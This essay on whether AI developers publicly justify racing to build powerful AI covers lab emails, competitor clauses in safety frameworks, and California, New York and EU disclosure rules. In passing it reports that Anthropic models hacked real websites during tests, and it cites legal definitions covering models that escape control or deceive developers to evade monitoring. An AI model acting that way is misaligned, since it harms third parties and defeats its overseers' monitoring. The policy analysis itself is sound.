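An invented case shows what a company can miss even if it applies the hypothetical test conscientiously. Labs A and B are the only developers close to building a dangerous kind of AI. Each puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% if it leads and 15% if the other does. Each thinks racing adds 3 percentage points to that chance, whether one lab races or both do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports this last assumption on the grounds that racing means putting the goal of arriving first ahead of reducing risk.

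If only one lab races, it takes the lead. If both race, or both hold back, each has an even chance of leading, so the risk is halfway between 5% and 15%, or 10%, before the extra points for racing. The two labs therefore estimate the following risks:

| What the labs do | Risk by A's figures | Risk by B's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10% | 10% |
| Only A races | 8% | 18% |
| Only B races | 18% | 8% |
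| Both race | 13% | 13% |

If B races, A estimates the risk at 13% if A races too and 18% if A holds back. If B holds back, A estimates it at 8% if A races and 10% if A doesn't. Racing is better for A whatever B does. B's figures mirror A's, so both labs race, and the risk is 13% by either lab's figures. It would have been 10% if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

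A applies Kant's test to its maxim, the race rule, which it follows to keep the risk as low as it can. If A announced the rule, B would go on racing as it already planned to, and A would still prefer 13% to 18%. The announcement would not defeat A's purpose, so the maxim passes. Luban's amendment makes no difference here, because it applies only when resistance defeats the plan. B's maxim passes in the same way. Both labs have applied the test honestly, and both are contributing to an outcome that each considers worse than one they could have had together.

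A more thorough thought experiment would help A a little. Rawls asks whether everyone could rely on a principle. If A asked this, it would notice that both labs may end up racing, but it still wouldn't know B's figures. If A believes that B is racing for money or dismisses the danger, it has no reason to expect B to want an agreement. Once both labs publish their estimates, each can see that the other also prefers 10% over 13%. Each can also see that the other considers itself the careful one, so at least one of them is wrong.

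Outsiders also learn that, by both labs' figures, holding back together is better than racing together, so they don't have to decide which lab is more careful. An outsider who gave the two sets of figures equal weight would put the risk at 13% if anyone races and 10% if nobody does.

Disclosure alone does not solve the dilemma. If B keeps a promise to hold back, A can still lower its own estimate from 10% to 8% by racing in secret. The labs would need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. They might also need a government's permission, since an agreement between rivals to slow down could break competition law.

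But disclosure may also change the labs' estimates. Suppose A studies B's estimates and the reasons for them and concludes that the labs differ less than it thought, with a risk of 8% if A leads and 12% if B does. If A now races while B holds back, the risk is 11%, compared with 10% if both hold back, so A no longer gains by cheating. A would still race if B did, because the risk is 13% if both race and 15% if only B does, so A needs to know what B is doing. If B revises its estimates in the same way, each lab wants to hold back as long as the other does, and they need only a reliable way to check. The same is true with the original estimates if racing adds more than 5 points of risk instead of 3.

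Real races have more than two developers, and some of them may not care about the risk. A single determined racer could make it pointless for the others to hold back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes developers who worry about catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, and reports that Elon Musk takes part in the race because he believes it would happen even without him. It concludes that ending the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Publishing estimates would not create that coordination, but it would show which developers have a reason to want it and which have said they are worried but cannot say how much.

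### What to publish and what to show inspectors

Published estimates are useful only if they are honest. Lab A could exaggerate the danger of Lab B taking the lead in order to win support for restrictions on B, or understate its own risk to avoid restrictions on itself. The public cannot check this without evidence, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. This suggests a middle position, in which developers would have to publish their rules, reasons and risk estimates and show the evidence behind them to independent inspectors, but would not have to disclose model weights or hazardous details to either group.

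The first tier includes the race rule if the company acts on it, any conditions under which the company would loosen a safeguard, and its estimates of the risk with and without a race. People can use this information without knowing how a neural network works. Lazar thinks an explanation is good enough if a reasonably competent citizen could use it to judge whether someone is exercising power properly, and he expressly does not ask for the technical workings of the most complex models.

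A company may object that it has no real estimate of the risk, because nobody can measure the chance of something that has never happened, and that a published figure of 5% would look far more precise than it is. That is a fair objection to a single number, but the company could publish a range or describe in words how it compares the dangers. It already makes such a comparison when it says the world is safer with it in front, and it can't justify racing with a view of the risk that is too vague to write down.

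Bruno thinks officials should publish settled rules while the rules are still in force, though they need not deliberate in public. In his example, the American program of killing suspected terrorists by drone, the government should have explained its rules for choosing targets while it was using them, but it could have waited until after a strike to disclose the strike's general location and the number of people killed. An AI company would do the equivalent by publishing its rule for releasing models before it releases one under that rule, and reporting afterwards on how it applied the rule.

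Bruno also thinks people can lose the right to keep something confidential by boasting about it. In 2016 Donald Trump and Mike Pence took credit for saving 1,100 factory jobs through a deal between Indiana and the manufacturer Carrier. The deal was not yet final, but Bruno argues they could no longer justify hiding the rest of its terms. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises a safety commitment should publish the exceptions to it. Abiri points out that Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and that the company told *TIME* that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on it. Anthropic disclosed the exception, but readers of the constitution still cannot tell what rules apply to those models.

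Inspectors need much more, including full test results, incident records, internal forecasts and whatever the company has used to judge its rivals. An inspector with access to both A and B could check the race rule's central claim, that the other lab is less careful. Neither lab can check it properly, because neither can see inside the other.

But reading documents is not enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI governance arrangements on three conditions of accountability: information, debate and judgment. An arrangement is strong only if all three work before an independent forum that has shown it can enforce its decisions. It is strained if the information depends on self-reporting, and failing if there are no consequences. If an inspector can look at everything but can't question anyone, or if the inspector's findings have no consequences, the company's arrangement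 would be in the lowest category.

Inspections cannot replace public disclosure either. In 2013 President Obama defended the drone program partly by pointing out that Congress had been briefed on it. Bruno answers that confidential briefings were not enough, because the government owed the public a justification, not just oversight. A company that explains its race rule to a regulator in private has met only part of its duty.

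The public loses little when a company withholds weights and hazardous details. Inspectors can test a model on the company's own machines without taking a copy, and they can report that it gives useful help with a pathogen without repeating that help. Under the middle position, nobody can demand that a developer publish its weights. Some developers choose to, and the position does not forbid this, though the danger may be a reason to. A company will be tempted to call embarrassing facts hazardous. The remedy is second-order publicity, in which the company publishes its rule for what counts as hazardous and inspectors check whether the withheld material fits the rule.

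### Which public

A developer owes this first tier to people who are harder to identify than those a minister answers to. A company in California may endanger people in Lagos and Jakarta who have never used its products and cannot vote in American elections.

Lazar says that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community they govern, which authorizes them. This works for a state, but no such community exists for a company whose decisions affect the whole world. Abiri calls this problem the "political community deficit". He observes that Claude operates in dozens of countries, while a team in San Francisco decided its values. Even the 2023 experiment consulted only Americans. Abiri also warns against confusing transparency with democratic authorization, since publishing a document does not make those who wrote it accountable to the people it affects.

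Bruno's distinction between representation and liberty gives a better answer about disclosure, if not about authority. An official owes an account to the people she represents, who usually live in one country. The duty to justify an infringement of liberty crosses borders, and Bruno applies it to corporations as well as states when they infringe basic freedoms abroad. If putting people at serious risk counts as an infringement, the developer owes everyone at risk an account of its rules, reasons and risk estimates, and a global catastrophe puts everyone at risk. Apart from translation, publishing this information worldwide costs hardly more than publishing it at home.

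Information gives people in Lagos something to take to their own government, which can restrict the product, negotiate with the company's home country or press for a treaty. It doesn't give them a vote on what the company does, and probably only an international agreement could. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for binding public law and for channels through which the affected publics can contest and help shape the rules. A small country may not have much leverage, especially over companies that, as Singh and Reuel write in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, are beginning to rival states in political, economic and technical power. It has even less if its government doesn't know what rule the company is following.

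People in other countries have little reason to trust inspectors who answer only to Washington or Beijing, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its leading laboratories. If each country inspected its own companies and published its conclusions in a common format, outsiders could at least compare them. That would be weaker than joint inspection, because a government that wants its companies to win shares some of their motives.

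A catastrophe would also harm small children and people not yet born. They could not respond to any disclosure, so the hypothetical test is the only one available for them. Rawls designed his choosers with this in mind, since they don't know which generation they belong to. A developer can ask whether such people would accept the race rule, but it should publish its answer so that others who can object may do so on their behalf.

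## 2015 to 2024: race reasons stated in private and in public

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not", he wrote, and if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would pay its staff like a startup but hold the technology for the world through some kind of nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints emails from public records, published the message in its issue *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

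This is the necessity argument, except that Altman gave no reason to think Google would be careless. He forecast that AI was coming and wanted someone else to build it first. He was also clear that he wanted to win. In a message of June 24, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed that the mission should be "to create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future.

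### What OpenAI told the public at its launch

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI did not mention Google or any ambition to be first in its launch statement, but it said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest.

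That sentence is a polite version of Altman's reasoning. It omits Google, which matters little because a maxim can be worded fairly without names. The more important omission is the forecast that almost certainly nobody could stop AI. Readers could not tell that the founders had considered the question and reached that conclusion, so those who disagreed could not reply to it.

The founders also thought about how the launch would look beside richer competitors. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The $1 billion figure was still useful as publicity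 in the everyday sense. The University of Toronto's profile of co-founder Ilya Sutskever, *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, called OpenAI a "$1 billion non-profit" in its headline. Because Musk had offered to make up the difference, the announcement was not necessarily a lie when OpenAI made it, but the public could not know how much of the commitment depended on him.

The founders could probably have announced their full reasoning of May 2015, and nothing suggests that doing so would have defeated its purpose. Google would have learned that some people wanted to beat it, which the launch made fairly obvious anyway. Most of the public had little fear of AI. Three days after the launch, *Fortune* columnist Lashinsky (2015) asked readers whether they were frightened of intelligent machines dominating humankind and answered "Me neither." Company leaders have since publicly stated much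 the same reasoning without ruining their plans. Musk has said that he joined the race because it would happen without him, and OpenAI's lawyers argued in open court in 2026 that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). These statements are limited evidence, since an established company risks less by being candid than a group that has yet to hire anyone. But the people OpenAI most wanted to hire would mostly have found the reasoning attractive.

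There was hardly any actual debate. Sutskever told the University of Toronto that the plan emerged from a dinner at a California restaurant, where the guests included Musk, Altman and Brockman. Nobody expects the founders of a laboratory to hold a public consultation first, but they were settling a question about everyone's future, and they could have published their answer when they announced the launch.

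### Openness as a way to recruit

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk, in an exchange that included Altman and Brockman, about an article on the dangers of releasing AI research freely. The article discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow so fast that nobody has time to correct mistakes. Sutskever reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment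 purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

The message comes close to the concealment rule, "We present ourselves as open while that helps us, and plan to close later", which fails Kant's test because people would stop relying on openness they knew was temporary. Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open, and the reason he gave for sharing in the meantime was that it attracted staff. A researcher choosing between Google and OpenAI in 2016 who cared about open science would have wanted to know both facts.

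Still, the message falls short of the rule in some respects. One reason Sutskever gave for closing, that a careless or malicious stranger could misuse the research, had nothing to do with advantage. He set no date and no level of capability beyond "closer to building AI". He was one co-founder writing an email, and Musk's one-word reply did not make it company policy. The message also combines two rules that we should probably separate. A company can easily announce that it publishes now and will publish less as the danger grows. It is harder to announce that it lets recruits expect lasting openness because that attracts them, and whether OpenAI did this depends on what its recruiters told people.

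OpenAI says it never concealed anything important. In its March 2024 post it argued that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and cited Musk's "Yup" as proof that he understood this. It also pointed to the free version of its chatbot, which it said hundreds of millions of people used, as a way of sharing the benefits. An email from before the launch, which OpenAI released later, supports its position. On November 20, 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this requirement. So the founders did not intend unlimited openness, and recruits could have learned this if their contracts did refer to the rule.

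This is a good answer to Musk, who had agreed to the plan, but a poor one to people who saw only the name and the launch statement. They could not have learned from a rule about holding back dangerous technology that OpenAI expected to stop sharing its science in general. The post's main text also cut off Sutskever's sentence after "not share the science" and replaced his remark about recruitment with an ellipsis. VentureBeat quoted the full sentence from the released emails, so a determined reader could find the missing clause, but that clause is the one that matters for the concealment rule.

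In the thread as Internal Tech Emails prints it, Musk appears to have forwarded Sutskever's message the same day to someone who signed his reply "Demis", presumably Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. If so, OpenAI's chief rival knew about the plan to become less open, and the reason for staying open in the meantime, long before OpenAI's recruits did. The silence would then be hard to defend as protection against competitors. The remaining reason is the one Kant would suspect, that OpenAI needed the people who might have objected. Their resistance would also have been morally justified, as Luban requires, because they would have been giving up other jobs based on a false expectation.

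We don't know how many would have refused. Salaries, colleagues and the chance to work on a new project surely mattered to most of them, and some would have agreed with Sutskever about the danger.

### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI itself announced the safety half of the plan in its Charter, published on April 9, 2018, more than two years after Sutskever's message. It wrote that it published most of its research at the time but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. The Charter did not mention recruitment, but anyone who joined afterwards had fair notice that OpenAI would become less open, and the company kept hiring. This is good evidence that it could have said the same thing in 2016.

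OpenAI's Charter had given notice that the company would withhold research only for safety and security reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both the competitive landscape and the implications for safety. Readers of the Charter could have foreseen the safety reason but not the competitive one, so they had only partial notice, as Pozen found with government secrecy.

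In the same document, OpenAI stated a version of the race rule. It said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affected society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Unlike Altman's 2015 message, the document also set a limit. OpenAI worried that late-stage development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and case-by-case agreements would settle the details.

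The promise does well under Kant's formulas. Announcing it does not defeat it, and it needs publicity to work, because it can reassure only rivals that have heard of it. It also follows from the race rule, since a company that races only because its rivals are careless has no reason to race against a careful one. The Charter turned that implication into a commitment that outsiders could quote back at OpenAI.

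The clause's weakness is that OpenAI decides which projects are careful enough. In the invented case of labs A and B, each lab thought the other the more dangerous leader, so if both had signed this clause, neither would have had to honor it, however close the other came to AGI. "Value-aligned" is also the kind of elastic term that Kant distrusted in treaties. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had not announced that any competitor met the description. Perhaps none did, or none was close enough to AGI, but OpenAI had published no method for others to check.

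The Charter involved somewhat more debate than the earlier decisions. OpenAI said it had refined its strategy over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. It did not name them or publish their objections, so the public could read only the final document.

### Anthropic explains itself in 2023

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave its reasons for building large models in *Core Views on AI Safety* on March 8, 2023. It argued mainly that safety researchers needed such models to study, not that it had to beat competitors. Nobody yet knew how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, it said, and the most serious problems might appear only in the largest models. The company admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, since research meant to make AI safe might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but too much caution would leave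 the most safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

Anthropic also disclosed a race decision. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back while a public release would have pushed the field forward, using it for safety research. It began to deploy Claude after other developers had narrowed "the gap between it and the public state of the art."

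Anthropic's essay is the most candid of the documents from these years. It gave the company's reason, the risk it feared and an example of the rule in use, so readers who disagreed with the trade-off had specific claims to criticize. But Anthropic published it about two years after its founding and only days before it opened Claude to general customers, so critics could influence its later decisions but not those two. The need to study large models also explains why a safety-minded laboratory would build one, but not why it would sell it. Selling it requires a further reason, such as the need to pay for the next model. Altman's message covers the commercial race more directly because it emphasizes arriving first.

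### How the private messages came out

The public learned of the 2015 and 2016 messages because two of OpenAI's founders fell out. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 and started the rival company xAI in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the company's founding purpose for profit. Days later OpenAI published some of his emails, including one from 2018 in which he told the company that it needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it" (Fortune, 2024). More messages, including Altman's of May 2015, emerged through the court case, and OpenAI released others in December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages.

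Musk's lawsuit produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust, although she found the evidence unclear (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). The trial began in late April. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and said substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). The limit for suing was three years, and the jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

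The dispute over timing was partly about what Musk knew. According to the Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the cap on investors' profits. The jury's answer concerns Musk, who had seen the founders' plans from the inside, and does not establish when an ordinary employee or member of the public could have known. Musk said he would appeal. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on May 26 that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and that his antitrust claims might lead to a second phase of the trial.

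### Does exposure years later count?

The messages are now public, and because Altman still runs OpenAI, people can question him about them. The exposure therefore has some value by Thompson's standard for temporary secrets. Legislators can compare a company's claims of openness with what its founders wrote, and executives elsewhere have learned that their emails may appear in court. That may lead them to decide more carefully, as Luban hoped, or only to write less down.

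The exposure came too late to change the decisions. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 because of its openness could not go back and choose differently in 2024. The public could no longer reconsider whether a second well-funded laboratory should enter the field, because by then there were several, and the companies could cite one another as the reason to continue.

The exposure also depended on luck. It took a co-founder with a grievance and enough money to sue, and the two sides chose much of what they released because it could be used against each other. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are an unreliable means of enforcing a nonprofit's obligations. A small donor or an employee would have had little chance of getting the same emails.

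The missing debate did not take place at the trial either. When a lawyer for Musk asked what an expert witness might discuss, the judge answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the case. The jurors heard a great deal about who had promised what, but nobody asked them whether Altman had been right that AI could not be stopped, or whether that would have justified trying to build it first.

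The two messages should therefore be judged differently. By the time Altman's became public, OpenAI and others had been openly giving the same reasoning for years, and people could argue with the rule while companies were still following it. The message's release also revealed the rival's name and how easily the founders had reached their conclusion. Sutskever's remark about recruitment became public only through the dispute with Musk, after OpenAI had already become less open. The people it concerned most could then read it as a historical record, but this was no substitute for being told at the time.

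## 2025 to mid-2026: safety promises that depend on rivals, and the first disclosure laws

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, covers models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It describes when OpenAI might lower its safeguards because of a rival. A passage that lets a company change its safeguards in response to competitors is a *competitor clause*. OpenAI's clause is close to a public statement of the relaxation rule, "We loosen a promised safeguard when a rival gains ground without it", which can pass Kant's test if the company announces it together with the promise.

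### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High in any of them, the company promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The competitor clause covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model at that level or above without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions would then do less to protect the world. Once it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it may adjust its requirements for that kind of capability, but only if

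- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

This clause is narrower than the relaxation rule because the rival must have both a dangerous model and weak safeguards. A rival's commercial success is not enough. The clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). One weakness is that OpenAI measures its safeguards against the careless rival's, so if the rival has almost none, being more protective is easy. OpenAI must also judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, but that is easier to conclude the more dangerous its rivals have already made the world.

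OpenAI could reach the same result less publicly. Before an ordinary release, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a rival's careless release has raised that baseline, the panel could find weaker safeguards sufficient without formally adjusting any requirement, and the duty to acknowledge an adjustment would not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might include the comparison, but it may summarize or redact what it publishes.

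### Anthropic's promises and Google DeepMind's

Anthropic's competitor clause works in the opposite direction. An appendix to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets out when the company will adopt stricter measures than those it has promised unconditionally. The main cases concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

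If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

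The race is most likely to happen when neither of these cases applies. If Anthropic is level with one careful rival and one careless one, for example, it has made no promise to wait, because it has no lead and not all its competitors are careful.

The two companies also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI must establish a fact about a rival before it may lower its safeguards, while Anthropic must establish one before it has to adopt the stricter measures. Evidence about rivals is usually poor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies. This uncertainty leaves OpenAI bound by its promise but does not trigger Anthropic's conditional promises.

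In his AI newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the February revision broke the company's commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that earlier versions had already allowed for revision if rivals did not follow. He thought it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but "not hard to change all policies for any reason".

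Karnofsky's point affects whether the change passes Kant's test, which is fairest when applied to the date of the promise. If the earlier text already contained a way out, Anthropic did not hide its maxim. But people remembered the commitment to pause. A way out that only specialists notice is general knowledge in Luban's weak sense, and members of the public can't rely on one another to know about it. Anthropic could have avoided most of the dispute by mentioning the way out whenever it advertised the commitment.

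The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a similar condition. Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the industry as a whole, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is vaguer than the other two clauses because it has no test for when a rival's conduct matters and no promise to announce a change. Semafor reported that a year later, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without action from regulators.

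### Who decides that a rival is careless

All three companies have told the public that some of their safeguards depend on competitors, so people can argue with these rules before anyone uses them. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with its plans for openness in 2016. But each company makes its own judgment about rivals when it applies its rule. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

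If the risks that other developers' models already pose play a major role in Anthropic's justification for going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. If Anthropic also finds the risk across the industry high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. This goes further than OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment, because it gives critics an argument to examine.

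In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had departed from the text in several ways, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It judged that all of these departures posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That may well have been sensible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself. The stakes were small, but the episode shows the limits of letting a company judge itself, because Anthropic wrote the rule, found the breach, decided that it was harmless and then relaxed the rule.

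A company can judge its own safeguards more easily than a rival's. Suppose OpenAI announces that a competitor has released a High model without comparable safeguards, and that OpenAI will adjust its own safeguards in response. Outsiders can test what the competitor's model refuses to do, but they cannot see how well the competitor protects its weights or monitors its users, so a company with strong but private precautions might look careless. The competitor could correct the mistake before OpenAI acted only if OpenAI gave notice, and the framework sets no notice period.

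Publishing the rule is therefore enough for the hypothetical test but not for actual publicity, because the public still can't see the facts that trigger the rule. Developers could show that kind of evidence to inspectors without publishing it.

### What the new laws require

Williams and Freund note that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In July 2025 the EU supplemented its act with a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the act.

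| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, comply with it, and justify material changes within 30 days | Same, with more detail | Send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary |
| Risks of a new model | Publish summaries of the assessments and results by the release date | Same | Send a full report to the AI Office; publish a summary where necessary |
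| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who report dangers | Developers may not retaliate, and large ones must offer an anonymous channel | No provision | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Redactions | Describe and justify them; keep the full text for five years | Same | Signatories may cut sensitive material from published summaries |
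| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds. Both states count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, which is much lower than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties.

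In both states, each developer writes its own framework and must publish and follow it, but neither state decides how safe a model must be. The EU relies more on a regulator. Its AI Office receives the full reports, and the public receives summaries at most.

California and New York require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification. A company that drops a promise to pause must therefore explain why. But a company that uses a competitor clause already in its framework has not changed the framework, so this provision would not require a justification. The company would only have to meet the clause's own conditions, since both states require large developers to comply with their frameworks. Adopting a vague competitor clause early therefore gives a developer more legal room than adopting a precise one, which creates enforceable duties.

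Even a precise clause may fall outside the law if the company keeps it in a separate document. OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California's law and the EU code. In it, OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic (2026) likewise lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a court treated only the compliance documents as the legal frameworks, a company that broke the conditions of its voluntary competitor clause might not break the law.

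The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid. Both states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that presented a safeguard as firm while secretly planning to drop it would probably violate this ban. A developer that hid its plans to stop publishing research, as under the concealment rule, might not, because statements about publishing research are not statements about catastrophic risk.

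### Who hears about incidents and warnings

The two states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stolen weights or a model that escapes control count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's website during a test and did modest damage, the developer would probably have no duty to report it.

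After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. Members of Congress led by Rep. Greg Casar wrote to ask about them. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether there were other incidents and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The letters are a useful form of actual publicity because elected representatives asked specific questions in public, although a letter cannot compel answers.

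The incident reports that developers must file don't reach the public either. Both states exempt these reports, and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, from public-records requests. New York's regulator will publish anonymized totals each year from 2028. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. But officials learn of failures that customers and neighbors may not hear about. Bruno argued against President Obama's drone briefings that informing overseers does not discharge a duty to the public, and that objection applies here too.

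Employees may be the only people who know that a company has misapplied its own rule. California lets them report evidence of a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and bars the developer from punishing them or using contracts to keep them quiet. The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside researchers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped whistleblower protections and third-party audits from the final version. Anthropic's policy promises its staff protection from retaliation and says the company will not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This is broader than California's protection but depends on the company keeping its word.

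New York's act gives the state's financial regulator wide powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the regulator cannot use them against a developer before January 2027. California's attorney general enforces that state's law, and New York expressly bars private citizens from suing over violations. Opponents of state regulation had hoped the federal government would remove these laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an order cannot by itself override a state statute. In January 2026 the law firm Kilpatrick advised companies, in *From Transparency to Oversight*, to assume that both states' requirements remained fully in force, since any challenge would need further agency action or a court case. New York's governor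 signed the amended act two months later.

### A legal duty to justify redactions

California and New York let a developer redact the documents it publishes under the law when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must then describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. This puts second-order publicity into law, because legislators openly debated the permitted reasons and the developer must tie each redaction to one of them, even though the public cannot read the redacted text.

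The duty's weak point is that nobody has to approve a redaction. The attorney general can ask for the full text within five years, so a developer that hides an embarrassment under "trade secrets" takes a risk. But by then the model has long been in use, so Thompson's objection to late disclosure applies. The duty's usefulness also depends heavily on how specific a justification must be. Readers learn little from "we removed two pages on security," but they can judge the reason without learning the method if the developer writes "we removed two pages on ways to disable our monitoring, because models and attackers could learn from them."

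Anthropic's own redaction rules are similar but looser. Its list of permitted reasons is open-ended, and its intellectual property category includes "other confidential business information". Since July 2026 it has required itself to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly, though often at a very high level. In its first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, Anthropic redacted one appendix completely, including the title. Readers could tell that something was missing between the appendices on protection levels and model weight security, but not what it was about. In Pozen's terms, this is only slightly shallower than a deep secret.

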